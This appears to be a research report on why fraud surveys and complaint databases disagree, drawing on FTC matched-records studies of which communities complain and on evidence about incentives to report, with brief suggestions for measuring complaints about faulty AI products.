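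The Bureau of Justice Statistics had expected about 12 percent of adults to be fraud victims, based on earlier studies, pre-testing and rates of identity theft, but it found about a tenth of that. *Findings from a Pilot Study to Measure Financial Fraud* (DeLiema, Mottola and Deevy, 2017) had tested an early version of the questionnaire on an online panel, and half of the respondents reported being defrauded in the past year. *The Impact of Survey Context on Self-Reported Rates of Fraud Victimization* (Beals, 2014) found a rate of 26 percent in another online panel.

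| Survey | Year | Defrauded in the past year | Who counts as a victim | Sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morgan | 2017 | 1.25% | Lost money to one of seven types of fraud and did not get it all back | 51,200 adults, in person or by phone |
| Gallup | 2025 | 6% | Lost money to a scam | 5,173 adults from a randomly recruited panel |
| FTC | 2011 | 10.8% | Experienced at least one fraud from a detailed list | 3,638 adults, by phone |
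| Beals | Published 2014 | 26% | Said yes to any of 20 specific frauds or to "other" | 3,000 members of an online panel |
| IPX1031 | 2024 | 30% | Said they had been scammed | National consumer survey |
| DeLiema and colleagues | Published 2017 | 50% | Lost money to one of seven types of fraud | 2,000 members of an online panel |

Some surveys of a single type of fraud have found more victims than the Bureau found for all seven types together. Langton and colleagues compared the Bureau's survey with 14 other sources, including a Microsoft survey in which 21 percent of respondents were victims of tech support scams. An AARP survey, which covered only investors, put investment fraud at 18.3 percent. One type of fraud can't be more common than all fraud, so at least some of these surveys must be badly wrong.

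Definitions account for some of the disagreement. The Crime Survey for England and Wales gives a rate of 6.4 percent if fraud includes identity theft, which is mostly misuse of a card or account, and 1.5 percent if it doesn't. The Bureau tried five definitions, some of which required victims to have asked for their money back or to believe that the incident was fraud, and got rates from 0.78 to 1.60 percent. The choice of definition therefore changed the Bureau's result by about a factor of two, far too little to explain why it found a tenth of what it had expected.

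The wording of the questions probably matters more. The FTC's 2011 survey asked whether people had paid for a business opportunity and earned less than half of what they had been led to expect. Someone who bought an honest franchise and ran it badly could answer yes. The Bureau instead asked whether people had been tricked or lied to.

During testing, the Bureau's researchers asked people who said yes to a fraud question to describe what had happened. Many had not been defrauded. Some had lost money on a legitimate investment or lent money to relatives who spent it on something else, and others complained of fast food that didn't look like the picture. The researchers rewrote the questions until such answers became less common. Langton and colleagues suspect that other surveys, whose questions may not have been tested as carefully, include many of these cases.

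The Bureau's questions may also have missed real victims. The FTC asked directly whether people had paid anyone who promised to remove true but negative information from their credit record. The Bureau first asked a general question about goods and services that had never arrived or had turned out to be scams, and it asked about credit repair only if people said yes. Someone who had paid a credit repair firm might not think of it when asked such a broad question.

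People also misdate events, often remembering something from two years ago as having happened last year. The Bureau corrects for this in its main crime survey but did not for fraud. Misdating would have raised the 1.25 percent figure, so it can't explain why the figure is so low.

The 50 percent figure is the easiest to rule out. In the pilot, 14 percent of victims said they had reported the fraud to local police or to a state or federal agency. If half of the 244 million adults in the United States had been victims, that would mean about 17 million reports a year. DeLiema and colleagues themselves cite about 1.2 million fraud complaints for 2015. Local police don't pass on every report, but it is very unlikely that they kept 16 million to themselves. People who join online survey panels are probably unusual, and the pilot was meant to test a questionnaire rather than to measure fraud in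 the whole population.

### The effect of calling it a crime

The Bureau added its fraud questions to the end of a long interview about crime, which may have made people less likely to mention fraud. Beals tested this idea in an experiment for the Financial Fraud Research Center, a joint project of Stanford University and the brokerage regulator's education foundation.

She randomly assigned 3,000 adults to three versions of a survey with identical questions about fraud. One version was titled "Crime and Fraud in the United States" and began with six questions about crimes such as robbery and assault. Another was presented as a survey of buying habits, and the third was neutral. In the crime version, 24 percent of people reported fraud in the past year, compared with 27 percent in the consumer version and 28 percent in the neutral one.

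The effect was larger for investment fraud, which 8 percent reported in the crime version and 14 percent in the neutral one. Beals had thought the effect might be smaller there, because investment fraud seems more obviously criminal than a bad purchase. The effect also varied between groups. The crime version cut the estimated rate from 22 to 12 percent among people aged 65 and over, but raised it from 26 to 33 percent among Black respondents. Survey designers could therefore create or hide a difference between groups just by changing the introduction.

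Overall, though, the crime version reduced reported fraud by only about a seventh. If the effect was similar in the Bureau's survey, a neutral setting would have raised its estimate from 1.25 percent to about 1.5 percent. As Beals points out, the experiment also can't show which version gave the most accurate answers. After thinking about robbery, people may have left out real frauds, or they may have left out grievances that were never fraud.

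### Victims who say no and others who say yes

When some researchers surveyed known fraud victims, many denied having been defrauded. Beals cites studies in which up to 70 percent of victims of some types of fraud did not say they had been defrauded, and the Consumer Federation quotes a Stanford review that puts the highest rate at 78 percent. If 70 percent of all victims denied it, surveys would find fewer than a third of them.

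But those are the worst results for particular frauds, and careful questions can reduce the problem. The Bureau first asked people what had happened to them, without using the word "fraud." It then asked those who described a fraud whether they thought they had been victims of one, and 77 percent said yes. A survey that asked only whether people were fraud victims might have missed the other 23 percent.

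Victims who deny being victims make survey estimates too low, but when a harm is rare, a small error rate among non-victims can outweigh this effect. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 people who take a survey are fraud victims, and 70 percent of them deny it. Suppose 5 percent of the other 980 wrongly say yes because they misread the question or count something that wasn't fraud. The survey will record 6 real victims and 49 false ones, so nearly nine in ten of the people it counts will not be victims. It will estimate the fraud rate at 5.5 percent, when the true rate is 2 percent.

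Surveys can overestimate fraud because non-victims far outnumber victims. If 20 of 1,000 respondents were defrauded, 980 people can wrongly report a fraud, while only 20 can fail to report a real one. The problem gets worse as the harm gets rarer, so it would also affect a survey about uncommon harms from AI. This is one reason to take the Bureau's low figure seriously, since its researchers worked harder than most to remove false positives.

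Surveys are also unreliable for finding out where people reported fraud. Langton and colleagues used the Bureau's survey to estimate how many complaints each organisation should have received in 2017, then compared the estimates with the organisations' records. About 169,000 victims said they had told the Better Business Bureau, but its scam database had only about 31,000 reports. Some victims may have confused the Better Business Bureau with another organisation, or complained to it without using the scam database.

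For IC3 the mismatch ran in the opposite direction. The survey implied about 58,000 complaints, but IC3 received 231,000. Much of the gap may come from complaints about failed scams, which the survey left out. In 2024 only 30 percent of IC3 complaints involved a loss. If the share was similar in 2017, about 69,000 of that year's complaints involved a loss, which is fairly close to the 58,000 expected from the survey.

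### A handful of people can decide the total

Surveys are worse at measuring losses than at counting victims, because a small number of victims lose much of the money. In a survey of 5,173 people, the size of Gallup's, each respondent represents about 52,000 American adults. One respondent who lost $100,000 therefore adds more than $5 billion to the national estimate. A respondent who lost $5,000 but accidentally types an extra zero adds $2.3 billion in false losses. Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research made this argument in *Sex, Lies and Cybercrime Surveys* (2011) and warned that many estimates of cybercrime losses depend mostly on the answers of one or two people.

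A survey can just as easily miss these victims. In 2024, 5,125 people aged 60 or over told the FTC or its partners that they had lost more than $100,000. They were 5 percent of the older adults who reported a loss, and they accounted for 68 percent of the money that group reported losing. If 6.7 percent of such victims reported, there were about 76,000 of them, or one in 3,500 US adults. A survey of 5,173 adults would include one or two of them on average, with roughly a one-in-five chance of including none and about the same chance of including three or more.

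Pollsters can reduce random error by capping or removing extreme answers, but the total will then probably be too low. The Bureau capped the largest losses in its published data to protect respondents' privacy, and Morgan notes that true losses were therefore higher than $3.2 billion.

### How much of the gap is underreporting

Each estimate of total losses implies a loss-weighted reporting rate, which is the share of lost money that gets reported. If Gallup's $68 billion is right, the $15.9 billion in the FTC's database was about 23 percent of the money lost in 2025. The Consumer Federation assumes 14 percent for IC3. The FTC's upper estimate of 2024 losses implies that its database held 6.5 percent of the money lost that year, and its lower estimate implies 41 percent.

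The limited evidence on larger losses favours the higher reporting rates. If victims who lost $10,000 or more in 2024 reported at the 20 percent rate that Gallup found for losses of $2,000 or more, the FTC's method would give a total of about $79 billion. If they reported at 45 percent, the loss-weighted rate of reporting to the police in the Bureau's survey, the total would be about $46 billion.

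True losses of $45 billion to $80 billion therefore seem more likely than $195.9 billion, though the evidence is thin. The 20 percent figure comes from a small group of victims, some of whom may have lost much less than $10,000 or misremembered whom they told. The 45 percent figure comes from a 2017 survey and concerns a different recipient.

On this reading, underreporting probably explains most of the gap between the FTC's complaint total and Gallup's estimate. The totals well above $100 billion differ from Gallup's estimate mostly because of the choice of multiplier. The IPX1031 survey does imply losses above $100 billion, but the share of adults it identified as scam victims was five times Gallup's.

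Gallup's rate of 6 percent is nearly five times the Bureau's, and it is harder to tell how much each cause contributes to this gap. Part of it may reflect a real increase in fraud, since the FTC's database received about 1.1 million fraud reports in 2017 and 3 million in 2025, though people may also have become more willing to report. The rest presumably comes from how the two surveys chose their samples and worded their questions, but nobody has run them side by side to find out.

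The most useful missing number for estimating losses is the share of people who complain after losing $10,000 or more. If the FTC had the customer records of a fraud in which people typically lost that much, it could estimate this share by matching complaints to those records, as it did for smaller losses.

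## Which victims complain: evidence from matched records

Devesh Raval, an economist at the FTC, matched customer records with complaints to find out which communities complain when scammers defraud them. He couldn't learn this from complaint data alone, because a town with twice as many complaints per head as its neighbour may have twice as many victims, or victims who are twice as likely to complain.

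### Nine frauds with customer lists

Companies that defraud their customers usually keep customer records. *Whose Voice Do We Hear in the Marketplace?* (Raval 2018) used such records to count victims directly. FTC staff found nine recent cases in which the litigation was over, the agency had the company's customer database, and there were at least 150 complaints.

Raval counted the customers as victims, including any who never noticed a problem. He then sorted these victims, and the complaints to Consumer Sentinel about the same companies, by ZIP code. Dividing complaints by victims gives the rate of reporting to Consumer Sentinel in each kind of area.

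| Case | Type of fraud | Victims | Average loss | Complaints per 1,000 victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case B | Not disclosed | 12,311,307 | $40 to $90 | 0.35 |
| Ideal | Payday loan applications | 2,010,169 | $30 to $40 | 0.70 |
| SimplePure | Dietary supplements | 681,124 | $90 | 0.95 |
| WinFixer | Computer security | 304,493 | $60 | 3.5 |
| Platinum | Payday loan applications | 69,576 | $110 | 7.3 |
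| PHLG | Money transfers for imposter scams | 2,641 | $500 | 109.4 |
| AdvStrategy | Business opportunity | 11,361 | $2,200 | 28.3 |
| Guidance | Business coaching | 6,696 | $1,600 to $8,000 | 28.8 |
| MoneyNow | Business opportunity | 1,801 | $2,800 | 143.8 |

The nine companies had 15.4 million victims between them, and Consumer Sentinel held about 9,000 complaints.

These figures also cast some doubt on the FTC's estimate of total losses. The 2.0 percent reporting rate the FTC uses for losses under $1,000 matches the simple average of the first six cases, but most of that average comes from PHLG. About 90 percent of the PHLG complaints went to Western Union or MoneyGram, which had carried the payments. The average for the other five cases is 0.26 percent. With that rate, the FTC's method would put losses under $1,000 at about $60 billion for 2024 instead of $7.7 billion. That seems far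 too high compared with Gallup's figure of $68 billion for losses of all sizes. But many victims of these five frauds may never have noticed the charge, and a survey would miss them too. Small losses may therefore make up more of the total than the FTC calculated.

### Fewer complaints for each victim

In three of the cases, majority-Black ZIP codes had more than twice as many victims per person as the national average. The table compares their complaints with the national average, which is set at 1.

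| Case | Victims per head | Complaints per head | Complaints per victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 2.62 | 1.82 | 0.69 |
| Platinum | 2.85 | 1.42 | 0.50 |
| PHLG | 2.20 | 2.45 | 1.11 |

Ideal bought the details of people who had applied for payday loans and charged them without providing any service. The complaints alone correctly show that Ideal hit majority-Black areas harder, but they greatly understate the difference. PHLG was the only one of the nine cases in which majority-Black areas had more complaints per victim than average.

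Areas also differ in income, education, age and much else, so Raval fitted a statistical model to 28,604 ZIP codes. For each characteristic, the model estimates one effect on the victim rate, β_V, and another on the complaint rate, β_C. If a characteristic changes by an amount *d*, the number of complaints per victim changes by a factor of

**exp((β_C − β_V) × d)**

If the two effects are equal, the factor is 1 and the characteristic doesn't affect how readily victims complain. The factor is 0.39 when the share of Black residents goes from 0 to 100 percent, so complaints per victim are 61 percent lower in an all-Black area than in an otherwise similar area with no Black residents. For the Hispanic share, the drop is 43 percent. The same formula gives a drop of about 38 percent for an area where half the residents are Black and about 24 percent where half are Hispanic.

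Consumer Action's *New report* (2018) gives lower figures, 44 percent for heavily Black areas and 36 percent for heavily Hispanic ones. These apparently come from an earlier draft of the study, which Raval published in the journal *Marketing Science* in 2020.

The same pattern appeared in most of the nine cases when Raval ran the model on each separately. Complaints per victim fell as the Black share rose in eight cases, by between 49 and 88 percent, and as the Hispanic share rose in seven, by between 38 and 73 percent. Some of these estimates are too imprecise to be strong evidence on their own. Anderson's survey also found that Latinos were less likely to complain, although its overall differences between racial and ethnic groups were not statistically significant.

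### Is it ignorance or distrust?

Victims in heavily Black and Hispanic areas might complain less because they don't notice the fraud or don't know where to complain. Raval tested both ideas by comparing the five frauds with losses of about $110 or less with the three in which people typically lost more than $2,000. He reasoned that people who lose thousands of dollars will notice and will make the effort to find out where to complain. If either idea explained the gap in complaints, the gap should mostly disappear when losses are large.

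The fall in complaints per victim associated with the Black share of the population was larger in the large frauds (80 percent) than in the small ones (52 percent), but the fall associated with the Hispanic share was smaller in the large frauds (47 percent) than in the small ones (76 percent).

This is good evidence that unnoticed fraud doesn't fully explain underreporting. It is weaker evidence against the explanation that victims don't know where to complain, because someone can lose a lot of money and still not know which agency to contact. Most adults in Gallup's survey wouldn't have known where to report a loss that large.

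Raval thinks low social trust is a better explanation. In the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, 39 percent of white respondents said most people can be trusted, compared with 16 percent of Black and 17 percent of Hispanic respondents. People who feel shut out of society may see little point in a complaint that mainly helps others. But the study has no data on individual victims' trust, so it can't show that the less trusting victims were the ones who didn't complain.

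Distrust of government in particular is a weaker explanation for the gap. Black and Hispanic respondents were at least as likely as white respondents to trust government administrators, and the gap also appears in complaints to the Better Business Bureaus, which are private. But the fall in the Black share was 82 percent for complaints to government and 51 percent for complaints to the bureaus, so distrust of government may still contribute. In the Ideal case, which had many complaints of both kinds, the two figures were much closer: 70 and 63 percent.

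If the problem is trust, making it easier to complain may not close the gap. *Amplifying Consumers' Voice* (Grosz and Raval, 2024) found that when the FTC redesigned its complaint website, complaints rose by fairly similar amounts across demographic groups.

### Why heavily Black areas still file more complaints

A companion study, *Which Communities Complain to Policymakers?* (Raval 2019), analysed 7.1 million complaints that reached Consumer Sentinel between 2014 and 2018. This time Raval had no customer lists, so he could only measure complaints per head. All-Black areas filed 43 percent more complaints per head than otherwise similar areas with no Black residents.

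Much of that difference has little to do with fraud. Coughlan (2016), commenting on an early version of Raval's work, had asked whether people in heavily Black areas might have a wider range of problems to complain about. The later data suggest they do. In all-Black areas, complaints about credit bureaus were about six times as common and complaints about banks and lenders nearly three times as common, while complaints about fraud were only 7 percent more common.

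For fraud, the results of the two studies fit together. All-Black areas file 1.07 times as many fraud complaints per head but only 0.39 times as many per victim, so they should have about 1.07 ÷ 0.39 = 2.7 times as many victims per head. Raval did this calculation for each ZIP code separately, giving more weight to complaints from places where victims rarely complain. A complaint from a typical majority-Black ZIP code counts about twice as much as one from the median ZIP code. In Los Angeles, complaints from South Central count more than double, and those from Malibu count less than one. With these weights, the picture of who suffers fraud changes a good deal:

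| Comparison, other things equal | Fraud complaints per head | Estimated fraud victims per head |
|---|---|---|
| All-Black area against one with no Black residents | 7% higher | 161% higher |
| All-Hispanic area against one with no Hispanic residents | 47% lower | 6% higher |
| Fully urban area against a fully rural one | 9% higher | 53% higher |

An agency that relied on complaints would think that fraud was about half as common in Hispanic areas and hardly more common in Black areas. It might then send its investigators and public education elsewhere. Unadjusted figures matter more for that decision, because an agency has to deal with places as they are. In Raval's unadjusted estimates for 2015, all-Black areas had about 3.5 times as many victims per head as areas with no Black residents, but only 30 to 40 percent more complaints.

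The FTC knew that low complaint rates could hide problems. Its 2016 plan for reducing fraud in Black and Hispanic communities included a pilot programme to visit areas that filed few fraud complaints. This is a sensible way to find neglected Hispanic areas, but it could miss heavily Black areas, where victims are less likely to complain but are numerous enough that the complaint rate looks normal.

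The estimates of victims per head assume that people behave in other frauds as they did in the nine Raval studied, and he advises treating the estimates cautiously. Wei, Méndez and colleagues (2021) provide some support in *Serving Communities of Color*, an FTC staff report. They found that in cases about payday loan applications, student debt relief and certain business opportunities, the largest number of affected consumers lived in predominantly Black communities. This check isn't fully independent, because Raval contributed to the report and his nine cases also included payday loan and business opportunity frauds.

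### Different agencies hear from different places

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency that oversees banks, lenders and debt collectors, also sends its complaints to Consumer Sentinel. In the companion study, Raval compared the three largest contributors:

| Complaints per head, compared with an area that has no such residents | FTC | Better Business Bureaus | CFPB |
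|---|---|---|---|
| All residents Black | 14% higher | 63% higher | 273% higher |
| All residents Hispanic | 27% lower | 45% lower | 29% higher |
| All residents college-educated | 68% higher | 45% higher | 254% higher |

Hispanic areas complain more than others to the CFPB but less to the FTC, so a researcher who used only one source could be misled. A similar difference between sources may explain why two earlier studies that Raval describes, one of mortgage complaints to the CFPB and the other of complaints to the Better Business Bureau in Wisconsin, reached opposite conclusions about Hispanic residents, older people, graduates and income.

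Subject matter explains some of the difference, since 94 percent of the CFPB's complaints concern banks, debt collection, credit bureaus or credit cards, compared with about 2 percent of the FTC's. But when Raval looked only at those four subjects, all-Black areas still filed 276 percent more complaints to the CFPB and only 100 percent more to the FTC. Education made almost no difference to financial complaints to the FTC but a very large difference to those to the CFPB. Perhaps graduates are more likely to have heard of the CFPB, a much newer agency.

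Nobody has matched CFPB complaints to a list of victims in this way, so it is unclear whether the high complaint rate from Black areas reflects more harm from banks and lenders or a greater willingness to complain to the CFPB.

### When the economy changes

Researchers who follow complaints over time also have to make an assumption about the reporting rate. In *The Cyclicality of Fraud*, Raval and Rosenbaum asked whether fraud rises or falls when local employment changes. They pooled ten sets of complaints, including those from the FTC, the FBI and a large money transfer company, and controlled for population, lasting differences between places and nationwide changes from year to year. A 10 percent rise in employment was associated with anything from a 5 percent fall in complaints to a 2 percent rise, depending on the model. They conclude that fraud overall doesn't follow the business cycle.

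That conclusion requires the reporting rate to stay the same when employment changes. Raval and Rosenbaum acknowledge this and note that the rate might change because people in a recession have more time to complain and need the money more. If a recession reduced fraud by 5 percent but made victims 5 percent more likely to complain, the number of complaints would hardly change, hiding the fall in fraud.

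Their findings about particular frauds are probably more reliable. When employment grew by 1 percent, complaints about investments rose by about 2.8 percent, while complaints about debt collection fell by about 5.6 percent. A general change in willingness to complain would push both in the same direction, so it can't easily explain why one rose and the other fell.

The same defence is weaker for the size of losses. When employment rose, complaints about losses over $10,000 rose and complaints about losses of up to $100 fell. Small frauds may multiply in bad times, but the same pattern would appear if people reported a $50 loss only when they were short of money.

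### Areas, not people, and only frauds that were caught

Raval's matched data describe ZIP codes, so they can't show that Black or Hispanic victims complain less than their white neighbours. Everyone in a heavily Black area might be less likely to complain, whatever their race. Victims may also differ from their neighbours, since someone in a rich suburb who applies for a payday loan is probably not typical of the suburb.

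The comparison between ZIP codes that are 0 and 100 percent Black is also more extreme than most of the evidence behind it. Half of Americans live in ZIP codes that are less than 5 percent Black, and only about 1 percent live in ones that are more than 88 percent Black. The 61 percent figure therefore depends partly on the shape of the model. The direction of the effect is more certain than its size, since simple comparisons of majority-Black areas with the national average mostly show the same direction.

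The choice of cases is harder to correct for. The FTC uses complaints to decide which companies to investigate, and Raval needed at least 150 complaints for each case. If some frauds mainly hit communities that seldom complain, those frauds are the most likely to be missing from the study, and the true gap could be larger than Raval found.

### Matching AI logs to complaints

Raval suggests that others could use his method wherever they have data on both a product's users and the people who complain about it, and he gives Amazon as an example. Many AI products could meet that condition. Suppose a fault in an AI shopping agent makes it place some orders twice. The business that deploys the agent could search its logs for every duplicate order, count the affected users in each area, and compare these counts with complaints to its own help desk and to a regulator. The comparison would show what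 share of affected users complained to each, and which users did not complain.

The search has to find affected users without relying on their complaints. If the deployer examines only the accounts of people who got in touch, every victim it finds will have complained. The deployer must also keep its logs until someone discovers the fault. Consumer Sentinel keeps complaints for only five years, and Raval could study some older frauds only because the FTC's legal teams had saved the complaints. The regulator would need to record which AI product each complaint was about, which is difficult if the person complaining doesn't know.

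Privacy need not be a major obstacle. Raval's comparison uses only the number of victims and the number of complaints in each ZIP code, so a deployer could give a regulator counts instead of names or conversations. But the deployer would have to agree to share them, or the law would have to require it. The FTC had the customer lists because it had sued the companies, and a regulator that wants to measure reporting before suing would need another right to the data.

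Faults would often affect too few users for this method to work. Reaching the 150 complaints that Raval required takes about 430,000 victims at the complaint rate in Case B, but only about 1,000 at the rate in MoneyNow. The method therefore suits faults that affect very many people slightly, or fewer people badly enough that they complain.

Matching complaints to logs works best when the log records the harm itself. A duplicate order, like a fraudulent charge, is a loss that appears in the data. If a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, the log shows who received it but not who followed it, so the deployer would have to ask a sample of those users what they did next.

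## What changes people's willingness to report

In Gallup's survey, most victims who told nobody about a scam said that reporting wouldn't get their money back. People can be wrong about their own motives, so it helps to check what they did when the rewards or drawbacks of reporting changed. Examples include new refunds for fraud victims in Britain, the relocation of a complaints office in Chicago, the #MeToo movement and limited immunity for American pilots, though the quality of the evidence varies a lot.

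### Refunds for British scam victims

Since 7 October 2024, British banks and other payment firms have had to refund eligible victims of authorised push payment (APP) fraud. The victim's bank pays the refund, up to £85,000 per claim, and recovers half of it from the bank that received the money. The Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) introduced the rule and commissioned Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026).

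The victim must report the scam to the bank promptly, and no later than 13 months after the last payment. They must also answer reasonable questions and either let the bank pass the details to the police or, if the bank asks, go to the police themselves. The bank can refuse a refund if the victim was grossly negligent in failing to meet these requirements or heed a clear warning, and it can deduct up to £100 from a refund. Neither exception applies to people whose vulnerability made it hard for them to protect themselves. The rule doesn't cover international transfers, payments to crypto exchanges or ordinary disputes with a seller.

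The reward for reporting grew less than this might suggest, because many large banks had already signed a voluntary refund code. In 2023, those banks returned 68 percent of the money their customers lost to these scams. According to A&O Shearman's *UK PSR independent review of APP reimbursement policy* (2026), the overall reimbursement rate rose from 54 to 65 percent. Few people knew about the policy change.

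After the rule took effect, some measures of fraud rose and others fell. The table includes figures from UK Finance and from Plenitude Consulting's *PSR Publishes Latest APP Scams Reimbursement Dashboard* (2026).

| Measure | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of scams, by date of payment (Frontier Economics) | April to December 2023 | October 2024 to September 2025 | 21% lower |
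| Scam payments per month, by date of payment (Frontier Economics) | 39,600 | 34,700 | 12% lower |
| Value of claims, by date the bank closed them (UK Finance) | £484 million in 2024 | £576 million in 2025 | 19% higher |
| Number of claims in the rule's first year (Plenitude Consulting) | Not given | About 269,000 | About 15% lower |

Much of the disagreement comes from the delay between scams and reports. Victims of investment scams can take 18 months or more to report them, so UK Finance's total for 2025 includes many scams that happened before the rule. To compare periods fairly, Frontier Economics counted only losses that victims reported within six months of the payment. But it collected the data in December 2025, when victims of scams from July to September had not yet had six months to report them. The true fall may therefore be smaller than 21 percent.

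Slow reporting of investment scams can't explain the whole difference, because even without those scams, claims in UK Finance's data were 21 percent higher in the second half of 2025 than in the second half of 2023. Some of the rise probably came from an increase in scams, since scam payments became more frequent again from April 2025 and passed their 2023 peak by June. But claims would also rise if a larger share of victims asked for refunds.

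Most of the new scam payments were small, and many were for goods that never arrived. Victims have usually been least likely to report small losses, so if they became more willing to claim, reports of small losses might well rise first. Frontier Economics offers other explanations, including overall growth in electronic payments and fraudsters splitting one large payment into several small ones to avoid a bank's checks.

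Frontier Economics found no conclusive evidence that willingness to claim had changed, though some firms it interviewed thought customers had become more willing to come forward. In the regulator's survey, 51 percent of victims had tried to get their money back, but the survey covered only scams since the rule began, so there is no earlier figure to compare it with.

This gap matters because even the figures based on payment dates count only reported scams. If victims became 10 percent more likely to claim, a 21 percent fall in reported losses would mean a 28 percent fall in actual losses (0.79 ÷ 1.10 is about 0.72).

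Banks probably prevented some fraud. The five firms that had received the most fraud relative to their transactions cut it by 52 to 94 percent, while the five that had received the least saw it change by at most 23 percent. The rule gave the worst firms the strongest reason to improve, though firms with an unusually bad 2023 would probably have improved somewhat anyway. Some fraud may also have moved to payments the rule doesn't cover. Between 2023 and 2025, annual losses from international APP scams rose from £21 million to £60 million, and losses from payments to crypto exchanges from £59 million to £153 million.

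The prospect of a refund can also attract claims that aren't about fraud. Banks rejected 7 claims as ordinary disputes with a seller for every 100 scams they confirmed. Nobody has a comparable figure from before the rule. Suspected false claims rose from about 1,500 to 2,600 a quarter, but a few firms accounted for the whole increase. Banks rejected only 0.2 percent of claims as proven fakes.

The regulator's own count (PSR, 2026) excludes payments made before 7 October 2024, so it started near zero and would have grown as victims noticed scams, even if fraud and willingness to claim had both stayed the same. It recorded 438,300 claims in the 18 months to March 2026, of which 301,500 were in scope for a refund. Claims rose for 13 months before levelling off.

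Yet on the rule's first anniversary, the PSR announced that claim volumes were down and said this showed firms were stopping fraud. That conclusion holds only if victims were as willing to claim as before and the earlier figures covered the same kinds of scam. The PSR now warns that its claims figures are hard to compare with UK Finance's because they differ in scope.

### A longer trip to complain

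Complaints against the police in Chicago provide clearer evidence about how the effort of reporting affects people's willingness to report. Ba (2020), in *Going the Extra Mile*, studied complaints about incidents between January 2011 and July 2014. People could start a complaint by phone, by post or online, but the city's oversight agency would not investigate until they had come to its only office and signed a sworn statement. On 19 December 2011, the agency moved that office about five miles, from the South Side to the Near West Side, which made the trip longer for some people and shorter for others.

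Ba compared complaints from the same police beat, a small patrol area, before and after the move, and used changes in other beats to estimate what would probably have happened without it. The table gives the effect of an extra 3.6 miles, one standard deviation of the distance.

| Complaints | Share signed | Fall in the chance of signing |
|---|---|---|
| All complaints by civilians | 46% | 8.6% |
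| Serious misconduct, such as excessive force or an unlawful search | 52% | 6.2% |
| Failure to provide a service | 31% | 16.3% |
| Failure to provide a service, Black complainants only | 25% | 40.3% |

The falls are relative, so a fall of 8.6 percent from 46 percent is about 4 percentage points. Distance discouraged minor complaints more than serious ones and had no detectable effect on white complainants. Black complainants may have had less reason to make the journey, because investigators upheld 2.7 percent of their signed complaints about serious misconduct, compared with 30.4 percent of those from white complainants.

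Beats that ended up farther from the office might already have been changing in other ways. To check, Ba repeated the analysis as if the office had moved in May 2011 and found only small effects that could easily be due to chance. The results were similar when Ba used travel time by car or public transport instead of distance. The study is still limited because its records show where each incident happened but not where the complainant lived.

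An official who followed only complaints could have concluded that police conduct was improving in neighbourhoods where it was getting worse. In mostly Black areas, an extra 3.6 miles reduced signed complaints per resident by 17.9 percent, while people there became more likely to be injured by police. In mostly Hispanic areas, an extra 2.4 miles went with 13.7 percent more use of force. The injury and force figures come from forms that officers must fill in, so they don't depend on anyone complaining. Ba found no significant change in the use of force across the whole city, which weakens this part of the evidence.

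Ba also used a statistical model to estimate the effect of dropping the agency's signature requirement. Investigations of service complaints would rise by about 38 percent and those of serious complaints by 5 percent, but the share of serious complaints that investigators upheld would fall by about 10 percent. Making it easier to complain therefore changes which complaints arrive as well as how many.

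### Publicity and #MeToo

The #MeToo movement took off on 15 October 2017, when a tweet encouraged people who had experienced sexual harassment or assault to write "Me too" on social media. The movement didn't change the procedure for reporting a crime, and at first it didn't change the law either. In *The Effects of Social Movements*, Levy and Mattsson (2024) collected police figures from 31 countries to find out whether the movement changed reporting.

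The study combined three comparisons: before and after the movement began, sexual crimes and other crimes, and countries with many and few Google searches for the movement. Relative to other crimes, reports of sexual crimes rose by 13 percent where the movement was strong and 2 percent where it was weak. In the full analysis, the estimated effect was an increase of about 10 percent over the first six months.

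That estimate narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.057), but several other methods and separate American data gave similar results. In a later version of the paper, Levy and Mattsson (2025) relied mainly on the comparison between sexual and other crimes. They again found an increase of about 10 percent, which lasted until their data ended, 15 to 27 months after the movement began.

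Levy and Mattsson tested whether reports of sexual crimes rose after #MeToo because more crimes were being committed. They used records from eight American cities that give the dates of both the crime and the report. Reports of sexual crimes more than 30 days old rose by 19 percent, and reports of more recent ones by 7 percent. Reports of crimes committed before #MeToo began in October 2017 also rose, and the movement can't have caused those crimes.

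A survey of students at 21 American universities in 2015 and 2019 also suggests that willingness to report increased. The share of sexual assaults that victims reported to a university programme rose by 5 percentage points, or 40 percent. The share of students who said they had been assaulted in a given year fell by 1.4 percentage points. The survey had no comparable group of students whom #MeToo hadn't reached, so other changes between 2015 and 2019 could have contributed.

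The survey also suggests why more victims reported. Among those who hadn't, the share who said the assault wasn't serious enough to report fell by 13 percentage points, although the two surveys offered slightly different answer choices. Shame did not become a less common reason, and students did not become more confident that officials would take a report seriously. Levy and Mattsson conclude that victims had come to see what happened to them as more serious. Similarly, people who had dismissed a chatbot's bad advice might take it more seriously and report it if they heard that it had harmed others.

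Publicity can also change the answers people give to a victim survey. After #MeToo, more people told the main American crime survey that they had been victims of sexual crimes. Levy and Mattsson think that people had become more willing to tell an interviewer, or had a broader idea of what counted as a sexual crime, and that crime itself probably hadn't increased. A researcher who checked the police figures against that survey would have seen an apparent rise in crime in both.

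### Immunity for pilots

Pilots who report breaking a rule are confessing to it, so they have a reason to stay silent that fraud victims don't. The Aviation Safety Reporting System tries to remove that reason. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started the programme in 1975 and arranged for NASA to collect the reports. Anyone, including pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics, can report a hazard, even one they caused.

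The rules are in the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021). NASA removes names and other identifying details from each report and sends the reporter a time-stamped receipt. The FAA promises not to ask for reports that would identify anyone, and not to use reports to punish people. If it learns of a violation in some other way, it can still investigate and formally find that the person broke the rules. But it will not impose a fine or suspend a licence if all of these conditions hold:

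- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that the person was unqualified or incompetent.
- The FAA had not found the person in violation of its rules during the previous five years.
- The person sent the report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

Reports of accidents, and of crimes such as hijacking, bomb threats and drug running, also lose their confidentiality. NASA passes them to the authorities with the reporter's name attached. The programme therefore protects people who make an honest mistake that doesn't end in an accident.

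Linda Connell of NASA told General Aviation News (2012) that immunity was "the big incentive" for people to report. According to the paper *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System*, reports to the programme grew from about 3,000 to 32,000 a year. This growth is weak evidence that immunity encourages reporting. The FAA offered immunity from the beginning, so nobody can compare reporting with and without it. Air traffic also grew, and more pilots presumably heard about the programme.

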